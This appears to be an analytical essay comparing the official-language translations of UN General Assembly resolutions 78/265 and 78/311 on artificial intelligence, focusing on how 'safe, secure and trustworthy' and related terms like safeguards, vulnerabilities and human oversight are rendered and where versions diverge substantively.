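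The French title translates "secure" well as *sécurisés*, a participle that suggests somebody has taken steps to secure the system. It uses *sûrs* for "safe", which keeps the English distinction, and the two adjectives avoid the confusion over the nouns *sûreté* and *sécurité*.

The Russian version translates "secure" as защищенных, "protected". The word before it, безопасных, already covers both safety and security, so the natural reading is that защищенных adds defence against something outside the system. That need not be a person, since Russians also use защищённый for a rugged phone that survives water and falls. But in a text about computer systems, intruders are the obvious threat, so the Russian title probably conveys the idea of attack as clearly as the English one.

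**Arabic.** The title uses maʾmūna for "safe" and muʾammana for "secure", so it keeps the distinction much as the French does. Arabic print usually omits the mark for a doubled consonant, and without it a reader could mistake muʾammana for muʾmina, "believing". The UN's file has an extra character between the m and the n, where that mark belongs, so the translators or typesetters seem to have included it to prevent the misreading.

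The adopted Spanish text, the UN General Assembly's *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), uses *seguros* for both "safe" and "secure". The translators could have used *protegidos* for "secure", but they kept the shorter phrase in both the preamble and the numbered paragraphs, so the choice was deliberate.

It also fits the translators' practice elsewhere in the preamble, where the Spanish twice has only *utilización* ("use") for the English "deployment and use". They evidently felt free to merge words they considered close in meaning, and they could easily have seen "safe" and "secure" that way. The hospital's program still falls under the Spanish phrase, because *seguro* covers attacks as well as accidents. But a Spanish reader can't tell from the phrase that the English text names two qualities, which engineers would test differently.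 Twelve Spanish-speaking countries, including Spain, Argentina and Chile, sponsored the resolution. Their delegations may have worked mainly from the English draft and paid little attention to the Spanish title.

**Chinese.** The UN General Assembly's Chinese version uses 可靠 (kekao), "reliable", where the English has "secure". A program can be reliable without being protected against attack, as in Lin and colleagues' checksum example, where the hospital's program was reliable until the outsider arrived.

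The Chinese phrase still covers protection against attack, because 安全 (anquan) means security as well as safety. Spanish also leaves that meaning to one broad word, but the Spanish phrase is visibly shorter than the English. The Chinese phrase has three adjectives, as the English does, so a Chinese official who compares the two has no reason to suspect a change. Someone who translated the Chinese back into English would probably write "safe, reliable and trustworthy".

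The Chinese version probably uses 可靠 ("reliable") for "secure" because 安全, the only natural Chinese adjective for "secure", also means "safe". 安全可靠, "safe and reliable", is a common pair in descriptions of products and equipment, and it reads as smoothly as "safe and secure" does in English. China's Global AI Governance Initiative also puts the two qualities side by side, but the pair is common enough that a translator would not have needed a particular source.

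None of the published versions explains these choices. The footnotes in the Chinese version, for example, only cite other UN documents. Translators may have recorded their reasons in working notes or in the UN's terminology database, and such a record would be more reliable than any guess based on the wording.

### The definition in the preamble

Resolution 78/265 defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" in its preamble, the opening part that gives the Assembly's reasons. Such a definition is unusual for a phrase of this kind. "For the purpose of this resolution", the phrase refers to AI systems outside the military domain, whose life cycle runs from "pre-design" to decommissioning. The definition describes these systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and "responsible". It also describes them as respecting human rights and international law, preserving privacy and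 serving sustainable development. The opening paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration also uses "human-centric" and "responsible" alongside "safe".

The resolution's definition mentions neither accidents nor attacks. "Reliable" is the listed term closest to safety in the technical sense. Privacy has some connection with security, since keeping personal data private means keeping intruders out, but the Assembly did not say what makes a system "secure" in any language. Under the definition, an attack on a hospital's program would matter mainly because it made the program unreliable. The Chinese title, which uses "reliable" for "secure", is therefore closer to the English definition than to the English title.

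All six versions exclude military AI. This matters most in languages where one word covers both safety and security, such as Chinese and Russian, because readers might otherwise take the word to include military defence. The definition does not exclude other kinds of state security, such as policing and the control of information.

"Reliable" was also hard to translate, because several translators had already used their best word for it in the title. The table compares the four English adjectives with their equivalents.

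| Language | safe | secure | trustworthy | reliable (in the definition) | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | safe | secure | trustworthy | reliable | 4 |
| French | sûrs | sécurisés | dignes de confiance | fiables | 4 |
| Russian | безопасные | защищенные | надежные | надежные | 3 |
| Arabic | maʾmūna | muʾammana | mawthūqa | mawthūqa | 3 |
| Chinese | 安全 | 可靠 | 值得信赖 | 可靠 | 3 |
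| Spanish | seguros | seguros | fiables | fiables | 2 |

Only the French version uses a different term for each of "safe", "secure", "trustworthy" and "reliable". It translates "trustworthy" as *dignes de confiance*, which leaves *fiables* for "reliable". The Canadian government's translation of the title of Biden's order uses *fiables* for "trustworthy". If the UN translators had done the same, they would have had to repeat *fiables* or find another word for "reliable".

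The French adjectives are also the same in the draft and in the adopted text in the UN General Assembly's Official Records, although editors changed other parts of the paragraph. For instance, AI systems that "veillent au respect de la vie privée" (see to it that privacy is respected) in the draft "garantissent" (guarantee) it in the adopted text, which is a stronger claim than the English "privacy preserving". The editors therefore went through the paragraph closely and accepted *sécurisés*.

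The Russian, Arabic and Spanish versions use the same word for both "trustworthy" and "reliable". This makes the definition slightly circular, because being reliable becomes part of the definition of a reliable system. The translations also lose part of the meaning of "trustworthy". For example, a lending program that gives the same biased answer every time is reliable, but few people would call it trustworthy.

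The Spanish, Arabic and Russian words used for "trustworthy" differ slightly in meaning. Spanish *fiable* means "trustworthy" when it describes a person and usually "reliable" when it describes a machine. Arabic *mawthūqa* literally means "trusted", so it describes whether users trust a system rather than whether it deserves their trust. Russian *надёжный* can describe a friend or a lock, but for a technical system it mostly means "dependable". The longer Russian phrase *заслуживающий доверия*, "deserving trust", would have been closer to the English and left *надёжный* free for "reliable".

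The Chinese version has the opposite pattern. It translates "trustworthy" closely as 值得信赖 (zhide xinlai), "worthy of trust", but uses 可靠 for both "secure" in the title and "reliable" in the definition. Chinese readers of the definition therefore see a word repeated from the title and learn nothing about security from it, while English readers see a new word, "reliable", and can tell that it is a separate requirement from "secure".

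The practical effect of the repetitions is probably small. Every version also requires systems to be explainable, ethical and respectful of human rights, so a government could not read the whole phrase as meaning only dependable performance without ignoring the rest of the sentence. The risk of misunderstanding is greatest when people quote the title alone, as speakers and journalists usually do. The Russian title describes AI that is well protected and works dependably, whereas the French title describes AI that deserves trust.

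### "Must" in the Chinese definition

The Chinese translators changed the grammar of the definition, which turns its list of qualities into requirements. In English, the qualities are part of an aside between two dashes, which says that "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems "are such that they are human-centric, reliable" and so on. In Chinese, the second dash comes earlier, after the mention of the life cycle, and the sentence continues with 必须 (bixu), "must". Safe, reliable and trustworthy AI systems, which here means AI systems in the non-military domain, must be human-centric, reliable, explainable and so on.

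This difference makes the Chinese version stricter when read literally. Its aside covers non-military AI systems in general and requires them to be human-centric, whereas the English phrase excludes systems that are not human-centric.

The most likely cause is the badly built English sentence. In it, the phrase "refers to" certain systems, "whose life cycle includes" a long list of stages, "are such that they are" human-centric. A connecting word is missing before "are such that", and every translator had to supply one. In Russian the systems are those "which are" (которые являются) human-centric, and in Spanish they "presentan las siguientes características" (have the following characteristics). The French translators turned the whole definition into a series of parallel verbs. The Chinese version reads well, but it is the only one of these that turns the description into a requirement.

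The same thing happens three paragraphs later, this time in the French as well. The English refers to possible approaches to governing AI "that are appropriate, based on international law". In the Chinese, such approaches 必须 ("must") be based on international law, and in the French they "doivent" ("must") be appropriate and based on it. Both translators seem to have used "must" because it was a natural way to list desirable qualities. Since the French has it too, it would be a mistake to read the Chinese "must" as a sign of Chinese policy. Neither "must" creates a duty, since both are in the preamble of a non-binding resolution.

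### Accidents and malicious actors

The paragraph after the definition restores much of the distinction between safety and security that the Chinese and Spanish titles blur. There the Assembly warned about the "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use of AI systems. The difference between improper and malicious is close to the technical difference between safety and security, and as at Bletchley, the words are easy to translate. The Chinese 不当或恶意 and the Russian ненадлежащее или злонамеренное both mean "improper or malicious", and the Spanish has "incorrectos o maliciosos". The French distinguishes systems that people use "à mauvais escient" (wrongly) from those they use "avec l'intention de nuire" (with intent to harm).

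The paragraph ends by warning that misused AI could "increase the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". All six versions mention both accidents and malicious actors, but the translators read "compound" differently. The French and Arabic translators read it as a verb, so in their versions misused AI makes existing threats worse. The Russian and Spanish translators read it as an adjective and wrote "complex threats" (комплексных угроз, *amenazas complejas*), and the Chinese version has "multiple threats" (多重威胁). In these three versions, misused AI increases the risk of such threats.

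The versions differ in meaning here, and the difference concerns deliberate attack more directly than anything in the title. No government's interests would explain how the languages divide, since Spanish matches Russian and Chinese, while Arabic matches French. The difference arose because translators had only a few days to translate an ambiguous English word.

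## Where the paragraphs of resolution 78/265 differ between languages

Resolution 78/265 has thirteen numbered paragraphs after its preamble, in which the General Assembly set out what it wanted from governments, companies and UN agencies. The longest, paragraph 6, has seventeen lettered parts. Each language version translates the three adjectives the same way in these paragraphs as in its title, so most of the differences between versions are in other words.

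The translators worked from the UN General Assembly's English draft. Their wording appears in the published Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic versions and in the French draft of March 2024, which editors revised before publication.

### "The standard of" in paragraph 2

In paragraph 2 the Assembly resolved to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. It then stressed "the need for the standard of" such systems "to promote, not hinder, digital transformation" and fair access to the benefits. The phrase "the standard of" is hard to follow because the resolution doesn't identify a particular standard, and the translators read it in three ways.

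| Version | Key words | Literal gloss |
|---|---|---|
| English | the need for the standard of … to promote, not hinder | |
| Arabic | معيار (miʿyār), "standard" | the need that the standard of such systems promote, not hinder |
| French draft | il faut établir des normes | it is necessary to establish standards |
| Chinese | 需要为……制定标准 | need to draw up standards for such systems |
| Russian | необходимость создания | the need for the creation of such systems |
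| Spanish | la necesidad de sistemas seguros y fiables | the need for safe/secure and reliable systems |

English phrases of this type have two meanings. A museum director who stresses "the need for guards to protect the paintings" wants to hire guards, but adding "the" before "guards" means that the director already has guards and wants them to do their job. The word "standard" is also ambiguous because it can mean either a document that lists requirements, like those engineers write for plugs and lifts, or a level of quality, as in "standard of living".

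The Arabic translators assumed that a standard existed or would exist, and wrote that it must help digital transformation and not hold it back. This is probably what the drafters meant, because "the standard" refers to something already known, and "not hinder" makes sense if they feared that strict requirements would keep poorer countries from using AI.

The French and Chinese translators took the phrase as a call for standards that somebody still has to write. The Russian and Spanish translators left the standard out, perhaps because they understood it as a level of quality, which the adjectives already express. The Russian translators also added the idea of creating the systems, which makes the sentence sound like a call to build more AI.

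If a government proposed an international certificate for AI systems with tests that were expensive for developers, an official using the French or Chinese version of the resolution could quote paragraph 2 in support, because there the Assembly stressed that standards are needed. An official using the English or Arabic version could quote the same paragraph against the proposal, arguing that an expensive certificate would hinder developing countries. In Russian and Spanish, the paragraph contains nothing about standards.

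All the language versions mention standards elsewhere, for example in paragraph 6(h) on training and testing. But the Assembly only encouraged governments to act on paragraph 6 "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities, while it attached no such condition to the need in paragraph 2. The difference between the versions is therefore real, but its effect is limited because the resolution is not binding.

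This difference is also hard to connect with any government's policy. French matches Chinese here and Spanish matches Russian, but the languages are grouped differently in their translations of "compound threats" in the preamble.

### Words for security in paragraph 6

In paragraph 6(f) the Assembly encouraged investment in safeguards, "including physical security, artificial intelligence systems security, and risk management". The resolution applies the noun "security" to AI systems only here. The table compares this wording with related phrases nearby.

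| English | Chinese | Russian | French draft | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems security, 6(f) | 人工智能系统安全 | безопасность систем искусственного интеллекта | sécurité des systèmes | seguridad de los sistemas | amn |
| securing data, 6(e) | 数据安全 | защита данных | sécurisation des données | protección de los datos | taʾmīn |
| online safety, 6(p) | 在线安全 | безопасность в интернете | sécurité en ligne | seguridad en línea | salāma |
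| safeguards, several paragraphs | 保障措施, "protective measures" | меры безопасности, "safety/security measures" | garanties, "guarantees" | salvaguardias, "safeguards" | ḍamānāt, "guarantees" |

**Systems security.** The Chinese version of 6(f) uses 安全 (anquan) for "security". In the title, 安全 translates "safe", while "secure" becomes 可靠, "reliable". Chinese readers will therefore connect 6(f) with "safe" in the title, where English readers will connect it with "secure". Someone translating the phrase back into English could easily write "AI system safety".

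The Russian version has the same problem, although its title has a separate word for "secure". In 6(f), the translators used безопасность, the noun that goes with "safe". They could have used защищенность ("protectedness"), which matches the title's word for "secure". They did use it in paragraph 8, where they translated the three adjectives as the nouns безопасность, защищенность и надежность.

In all the languages, the neighbouring phrase "physical security" suggests locks and guards, so readers will probably think of attackers when they read about the security of AI systems. But a ministry that paid to test whether a medical program makes mistakes could also report the spending under 6(f) of the Chinese or Russian text. Under the English text, it would more naturally report the tests as risk management, which appears in the same sentence. The ambiguity therefore gives governments little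 extra freedom.

Paragraph 6(p), on the gap between men's and women's access to digital technology, mentions "online safety", which probably includes protection from harassment and abuse. Arabic is the only translation that keeps the two English nouns apart, with *salāma* for "safety" here and *amn* for "security" in 6(f). French also has two nouns, but the translators used *sécurité* in both places. Given the subject of 6(p), readers are unlikely to take the phrase to mean only protection against hackers.

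**Securing data.** The French, Arabic and Russian versions translate "securing" with nouns related to their words for "secure" in the title. The Russian noun is защита ("protection"), which has the same root as защищенный ("secure"). The Spanish version also uses "protection", and repeats it for personal data in the same sentence. In Europe "data protection" usually means rules on privacy, so Russian and Spanish readers could think of how companies may use their data before they think of theft. The Chinese 数据安全 is closer to "data security", and also occurs in the title of China's Data Security Law of 2021.

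**Safeguards.** The noun "safeguards" occurs six times in the resolution, four of them in the numbered paragraphs. The Russian translators always wrote меры безопасности ("safety/security measures") or a slightly longer version of it, which puts the Russian word for safety and security into passages on other subjects. In 6(i), for example, the Assembly encouraged "appropriate safeguards to respect intellectual property rights". A register that lets novelists keep their books out of training data would be such a safeguard, but few Russians would call it a мера безопасности, a phrase they are more likely to see in fire safety instructions or at an airport.

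The purpose of the measures in 6(i) is clear anyway, as it is in 6(l), on safeguards for human rights, which mentions risk and impact assessments as examples. It is less clear in paragraph 8, which covers internationally compatible safeguards for people who design, test and use AI. In English these could include a complaints procedure for people whom a program has refused a loan, but the Russian wording suggests something narrower. The translators could have written гарантии ("guarantees"), the word Russian nuclear experts use for IAEA safeguards, which are checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

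### Vulnerabilities, incidents and human oversight

Some translations also change what developers and users should look for. In 6(b) the Assembly encouraged measures to find and reduce "vulnerabilities and risks" before an AI system is put into use. In computing, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, so the word makes the paragraph partly about security. The French draft has only *risques* there, though it uses "vulnérabilités techniques" in 6(c), which concerns flaws discovered after release. A French reader could conclude that developers should look for risks in general before release and leave weak points to their users, although "risks" can include weak points.

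The Chinese text uses two words for "vulnerabilities". Paragraph 6(b) has 脆弱性, "fragility", and 6(c) has 漏洞, "holes", the usual word for software flaws that hackers exploit. The first word is a little broader and could include a system that breaks down without being attacked. This difference hardly matters because the paragraph covers all kinds of risk.

The omission in the Arabic version of 6(c) is more serious. In English, users and outsiders should be able to report technical vulnerabilities, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents". The Arabic leaves out incidents. For example, a hospital's program might give a patient the wrong dose because the patient's illness is rare. Nobody misused the program, and engineers may find nothing that would normally be called a vulnerability. The English clearly covers this case, but an Arabic reader would have to stretch "vulnerability" to include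 it. Accidents are the core of safety in the technical sense, and Arabic is otherwise the language that best separates safety from security.

The French draft is stronger than the English on human control. In the English version of 6(k), the Assembly wanted to promote "human oversight" of automated decisions that affect people. The French has "faisant prévaloir le contrôle humain", literally "making human control prevail". A bank employee who reviews a sample of refused loans every month is exercising oversight, but human control prevails only if the employee can overrule the program. However, *contrôle* often means only checking, so the translators may not have intended such a strong demand.

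The Spanish version of 6(n) almost certainly contains a mistranslation. The English encourages "information-sharing on mutually agreed terms" between organisations that build, sell or use AI, so that they can learn from one another how to reduce risks. For example, a developer might tell a hospital about a fault under a confidentiality agreement. In Spanish, the organisations share information "sobre las condiciones mutuamente acordadas" (about the mutually agreed terms). Read literally, this would mean that the developer tells the hospital about the confidentiality agreement, not the fault. The translators translated nearly the same English phrase correctly in paragraphs 3 and 4.

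### Differences unrelated to safety

Differences elsewhere in the resolution help in judging how much the wording on safety and security matters. In paragraph 5, the Assembly called on governments to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". This is the firmest request in the resolution and the only one that asks them to give up a type of system. The Spanish version has only "derecho internacional" ("international law"), without "human rights".

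The Spanish request therefore covers more systems. A program whose only purpose was to guide fishing boats into another country's waters would break the law of the sea, but probably not human rights law. A Spanish-speaking government could include it among the systems to give up, while governments that read the other versions would have no reason to. By contrast, using *seguros* for both "safe" and "secure" doesn't change which systems any request covers.

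Paragraph 5 also covers systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights. The Chinese and French translators chose "excessive" (过度, *excessifs*), while the Russian and Arabic translators chose "unjustified". The English "undue" and the Spanish *indebidos* can mean either. Police who use face recognition might accept that it poses a large risk to privacy but argue that catching murderers justifies the risk. They could use this argument to answer the Russian and Arabic wording, but under the Chinese and French wording they would also have to show that the risk is not too large.

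Paragraph 4(e) has a plainer mistake. The Assembly wanted developing countries to be better able to "harness data and compute resources". In AI, "compute" is a noun meaning the computing power needed to train and run models. The Russian translators read it as a verb and wrote of the use of data and the "calculation of resources" (расчету ресурсов). The Arabic translators made a similar mistake. This is the resolution's only mention of computing power, which is expensive and scarce in poor countries. An Egyptian or Sudanese official using the Arabic text could not quote it in a request for help.

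Several translators also changed the strength of the Assembly's wording. UN drafters generally treat "calls upon" as stronger than "encourages", but in some paragraphs the Russian version uses призывает, "calls upon", for both. In paragraph 6 it translates "encourages" as рекомендует, "recommends". The Chinese version uses "must" in paragraphs 8 and 9, as it did in the definition, where in English the Assembly acknowledges the "importance" of further discussion and of fairer access to the benefits of AI.

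### Harmless, ambiguous and substantive differences

The table sorts the main differences by how much they could affect what a government does. A difference is harmless if it would lead nobody to act differently. It is ambiguous if the translation can be read with either the English meaning or another one. It is substantive if the translation loses the English meaning or gives governments something different to act on.

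| Paragraph | Difference | Seriousness | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Condition on a standard, call for standards, or need for systems | Substantive | Officials could quote it for opposite proposals |
| 4(e) | Russian and Arabic lose computing power | Substantive | The resolution does not mention it anywhere else |
| 5 | Spanish loses "human rights" before "law" | Substantive | Governments should give up more kinds of system |
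| 6(c) | Arabic omits AI incidents | Substantive | Some accidents no longer clearly count |
| 6(n) | Spanish has information about agreed terms | Substantive | Organisations would share the wrong information |
| 3, 8, 9 | Russian has "calls upon" for "encourages" | Ambiguous | Readers cannot tell firm requests from mild ones |
| 4 | Spanish has access to AI systems, not just to their benefits | Ambiguous | The English grammar allows both |
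| 5 | "Undue" becomes "excessive" or "unjustified" | Ambiguous | The English word covers both |
| 6(b) | French draft omits vulnerabilities | Ambiguous | "Risks" can include them |
| 6(e) | Russian and Spanish have data "protection" | Ambiguous | It can mean privacy rules or defence against theft |
| 6(f) | "Systems security" could be "systems safety" | Ambiguous | Only the neighbouring words point to attackers |
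| 6(f), 6(i), 6(l), 8 | Russian has "safety/security measures" for "safeguards" | Ambiguous | Other kinds of safeguard are easy to overlook, mainly in 8 |
| 6(k) | French draft has human control prevail | Ambiguous | *Contrôle* may only mean checking |
| 7 | "Trusted" data flows become "reliable" in Russian and Spanish | Ambiguous | A reliable flow may simply be one without interruptions |
| 3 | In the French draft, AI systems and not rules create an "enabling ecosystem" | Harmless | The phrase is too vague to act on |
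| 6(p) | "Online safety" could be "online security" | Harmless | The subject of the paragraph makes the meaning clear |
| 8, 9 | Chinese has "must" for "importance" | Harmless | The Assembly favours the same things either way |
| 9 | Spanish has "free" for "fair" competition | Harmless | *Libre competencia* is the usual term in competition law |

Three of the five substantive differences came from English phrases that a translator could misread: "the standard of", "compute resources" and "on mutually agreed terms". The other two look like oversights. None arose because a language has one word for both safety and security, although the shared word did contribute to some of the ambiguous cases, especially 6(f), where the rest of the sentence limits the ambiguity. Rewriting paragraph 2 would have done more to make the versions agree than finding a second Chinese word for "secure".

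The UN can correct a published text by issuing a corrigendum, a short notice of the error and the right wording. The missing "human rights" in Spanish is an obvious candidate, since the other versions all agree and the omission is hard to defend as a matter of style. But the UN library's catalogue entries for the resolution and its draft list no corrigendum. Editors had another chance to correct mistakes when they prepared *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its 78th session*, the collected edition in all six languages. In the separately published resolution, the Spanish paragraph 5 still has the wider wording.

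## Resolution 78/311 and the UN texts that followed

American diplomats led the work on resolution 78/265 and took its key phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", from American policy. China introduced the General Assembly's second resolution on AI, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. China kept the phrase in the English text. If a sponsor could influence how the UN translates the phrase into the sponsor's own language, the Chinese version of 78/311 should show it, but the UN's translators used the same Chinese words as they had for 78/265 in March.

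### A Chinese proposal written in English

The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is dated 25 June 2024 and marked "Original: English". Its 28 listed sponsors include China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Zambia, but not Russia or any Western country. Chinese officials may have sketched the text in Chinese first, but they submitted it in English. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) mentions four rounds of consultations, which were probably about English wording too.

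The resolution had 143 sponsors by the time it was adopted, according to *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024), a speech by the Chinese delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The United States supported the text, as ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American and Chinese resolutions complementary. The UN library's General Assembly record shows that the Assembly adopted this text, too, without a vote. It also lists a German translation alongside the six official versions.

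The translators had about a week in March and about three days in June. The UN General Assembly's Chinese draft and its French draft, *Intensifier la coopération internationale en matière de renforcement des capacités* (2024), both have the dates 27 and 28 June beside their job numbers. The 28th was a Friday, and the Assembly adopted the resolution the following Monday.

### What the English text kept from March

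The three adjectives occur five times in the adopted English text, which the UN General Assembly published on 5 July. One of the five is in the title of resolution 78/265, which the preamble cites. The nouns "safety" and "security" do not occur.

In the main passage, the Assembly stressed that AI systems "should be safe, secure and trustworthy". It then repeated most of the March definition, including the stages of a system's life cycle and the words "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive". It left out three qualities: preserving privacy, serving sustainable development and being "responsible". Privacy was the listed quality closest to security, and without it nothing in the list concerns attacks on a system.

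Resolution 78/311, adopted in July, added references to "artificial intelligence for good for all" and to a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented information society". It also moved the exclusion of military AI from the definition, where the March resolution had put it, to a separate remark that the resolution "does not touch" military uses.

Resolution 78/311, adopted in July, keeps the warning about "improper or malicious" design and use but omits the list of dangers that followed it in March's resolution 78/265, so it mentions neither accidents nor malicious actors. Chinese or Spanish readers could recover much of the distinction between safety and security from that list. In the July text, they can rely only on the phrase "improper or malicious".

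The adjectives matter most in paragraph 6, where the Assembly called for fair, open and non-discriminatory business conditions throughout the life of AI systems that have these three qualities. Suppose a government bars a foreign chatbot from its ministries because the chatbot sends their data abroad. If the supplier complains of discrimination, the government can answer that the chatbot isn't secure, so paragraph 6 doesn't cover it. An official who works from the Chinese text can make the same argument, even though the adjective in the position of "secure" means "reliable", because 安全 (anquan) covers both "safe" and "secure".

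### The three adjectives in translation

The Chinese, French and Spanish phrases in the table come from the June drafts, which editors could still change before publication.

| Version | safe, secure and trustworthy | reliable, later in the same sentence | Compared with the published March text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft | 安全、可靠和值得信赖 | 可靠 | Same words |
| French draft | sûrs, sécurisés et dignes de confiance | fiables | Same words |
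| Russian | безопасными, защищенными и надежными | надежными | Same words |
| Arabic | maʾmūna, muʾammana, mawthūqa | mawthūqa | Same words |
| Spanish draft | seguros y fiables | fiables | Same words |

The translators also kept their March words for "improper or malicious". For "safeguards", the Russian version again has меры безопасности, "safety/security measures". The translators evidently reused the earlier resolution's wording wherever the English was the same. This saves time and keeps UN documents consistent, but it also preserves weak choices. Chinese 可靠 again stands for both "secure" and "reliable", and Russian надежный again stands for both "trustworthy" and "reliable". Only a list of life-cycle stages separates the two uses of надежный, so a Russian reader could take the second for a careless repetition.

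### "Should" and "must" in the July definition

The English sentence is even harder to follow than the March one. After stating that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, it continues with "whose life cycle includes" eleven stages and then "are such that they are human-centric", where the first "are" has no clear subject. Each translator had to restructure the sentence, and the translations differ in what they require.

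| Version | The life cycle | Human-centric, reliable and so on |
|---|---|---|
| English | includes the stages | "are such that they are" |
| Chinese draft | includes the stages | 必须, "must" be |
| French draft | systems must go through the stages | must "donc", "therefore", be |
| Russian | должен включать, "must include" the stages | должны быть, "must be" |
| Arabic | should include the stages | "which are" |
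| Spanish draft | includes the stages | "están", "son", "are" |

In March, the Chinese translator used "must", while the others described the qualities without requiring them. In July, the French and Russian translators also stated a requirement, as the Chinese did. The English sentence begins with "should", so it is most naturally read as a requirement, and China's sponsorship cannot explain the French or Russian wording. This is further reason to think the Chinese translator used "must" in March to repair a broken sentence.

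Read literally, the Russian and French versions overcorrect. In Russian, a system's life cycle "must include" sale, among other stages, so a program that a university built for its own use and never sold would not meet the requirement. Nobody is likely to apply the sentence this way.

The Spanish draft, the UN General Assembly's *Aumentar la cooperación internacional para la creación de capacidad* (2024), has the opposite problem. It places the definition in an aside that describes AI systems in general as human-centred, reliable and ethical, and only afterwards states that they must be safe and reliable. An official could quote the Chinese, French or Russian version to support a rule that AI systems must be explainable, but the Spanish draft describes them as already explainable, which is untrue of many of them.

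### Signs of haste

The Chinese draft contains an error that China's diplomats would have had good reason to correct. In the preamble, the Assembly noted the benefits of "open-source software, open models and open data". The Chinese for an AI model is 模型 (moxing), which the draft uses for large language models in paragraph 7. But it translates "open models" as 开放模式 (kaifang moshi), which means open ways of working, so a Chinese reader would not learn from this sentence that the Assembly meant AI models. The confusion probably arose because the Chinese for "business models", later in the same sentence, also uses moshi. If Chinese officials had supplied or carefully checked the UN's Chinese text, they would probably have noticed the error.

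The resolution's central promise, in paragraph 1, is to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". The Spanish draft omits AI here, giving "la brecha digital y otras brechas digitales" ("the digital divide and other digital divides"), although its preamble translates the phrase correctly. The French draft describes the information society twice in a row in slightly different words, apparently because someone pasted in a second translation without deleting the first.

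Some translations improved in resolution 78/311. The Russian version of resolution 78/265 sometimes used призывает ("calls upon") where the English had only "encourages". In the numbered paragraphs of resolution 78/311, the Russian always uses рекомендует ("recommends") for "encourages" and reserves призывает for "calls upon". The Spanish translators also rendered "on mutually agreed terms" correctly each time, after misreading it once in March.

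None of these changes favours a particular government, and the most damaging slip in the Chinese draft affects the sponsor's own language.

### How China described the resolution

China's accounts in Chinese use different vocabulary from the UN's Chinese text. Three days after the adoption, the state-run newspaper China Daily explained the resolution in *每日一词* (2024), its column for people learning English. The column summed up the principles as 以人为本、智能向善、造福人类, "putting people first, AI for good, benefiting humanity". This summary includes neither the three adjectives nor 安全.

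The slogan 智能向善, literally "intelligence towards good", is the usual Chinese official counterpart of "AI for good". The UN translators instead rendered the principle of "artificial intelligence for good for all" as 人工智能造福所有人, "AI benefiting everyone". A translator copying from a Chinese original would almost certainly have kept the slogan. This supports the draft's label, which indicates that the UN's Chinese text is a translation from English.

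The China Daily column itself mistranslates how countries supported the resolution. Its Chinese introduction says that more than 140 countries co-sponsored it (参加决议联署), but the English sentence below describes them as "saying yes", as if they had voted.

In October 2024 the Chinese delegation to the OPCW described resolution 78/311 as the first consensus document on AI capacity-building, again leaving out the three adjectives. It named 安全, development and governance as the three aspects of China's Global AI Governance Initiative. It also proposed that the organisation discuss AI in relation to 化学安全与安保, "chemical safety and security". In that phrase 安全 means only safety, because 安保 (anbao) covers security, as in China's nuclear vocabulary. So Chinese diplomats do separate the two ideas where a specialist field has an established pair of words, but the delegation used no such pair for AI in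 this speech.

The UN's phrase reached the Chinese press in a slightly different form. A Xinhua report on foreign reactions quoted an official at Chulalongkorn University in Thailand, who welcomed the resolution as a step towards 安全、可靠和可信 AI. The last word, 可信 (kexin), is a shorter way of saying "trustworthy". The official was probably speaking English or Thai, so it was probably the reporter who chose 可靠 ("reliable") as the second term. That choice suggests that "safe/secure, reliable and trustworthy" was becoming a familiar formula in Chinese.

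China was still promoting cooperation on capacity-building in 2026. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, a speech to a group of countries that cooperate on capacity-building at the UN, Fu (2026) argued that global governance of AI must keep pace with the technology.

### Reactions elsewhere

Readers outside China also paid little attention to the three adjectives. The South Centre (2024), a Geneva-based research organisation of developing countries, described the aim of resolution 78/311 as AI that is "ethical, equitable, and beneficial to all". A short note by the American Society of International Law (ASIL) described the earlier American resolution as one on "safe and trustworthy" AI, omitting "secure" as the Spanish version does, although the English title includes it.

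The Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad, a Pakistani research institute, moved in the other direction. Its brief, *China-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, connects the resolution with "secure developments and deployments" of AI, and then with states' efforts to strengthen their own security. Its subtitle mentions strategic stability, a term from nuclear deterrence, although the resolution excludes military AI. The brief is in English, which has separate words for safety and security, but a reader can evidently still move from secure systems to the security of states because "secure" and "security" are already related words.

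### Security in the military resolutions

The Assembly's resolutions on military AI are mainly about the security of states. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain "and its implications for international peace and security". The UN's fixed translations of the last four words are 国际和平与安全 in Chinese and международный мир и безопасность in Russian. Security here means that states do not attack or threaten one another, and has little to do with whether a program works properly or resists hackers. Chinese and Russian speakers would use the same nouns, 安全 and безопасность, for the safety of a self-driving car.

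The UN General Assembly's earlier resolution 78/241, on lethal autonomous weapons, dates from December 2023. In the Chinese version, the Assembly is concerned about the effects of such weapons on 全球安全, "global security", including a possible arms race. The context makes clear that 安全 means security here. In the paragraph before, however, 安全 stands alone in a list of viewpoints from which new military technology raises concerns: humanitarian, legal, 安全, technological and ethical. The English has "security", but a Chinese reader could just as well take 安全 to mean safety and think of a weapon that malfunctions and fires on its own side.

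Within about a year, the Assembly's Chinese texts used 安全 for the quality of a civilian AI system, for the protection of such systems against attack, and for peace between states. In English the first would be "safe" and the other two "secure" or "security". The UN's procedures help distinguish the last sense from the others. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, prepared the resolution on autonomous weapons, whereas resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 went straight to the full Assembly and exclude military AI in every language. A diplomat who follows both subjects can tell from the agenda item which sense is meant, but the agenda item doesn't help someone who searches a collection of UN texts for the word.

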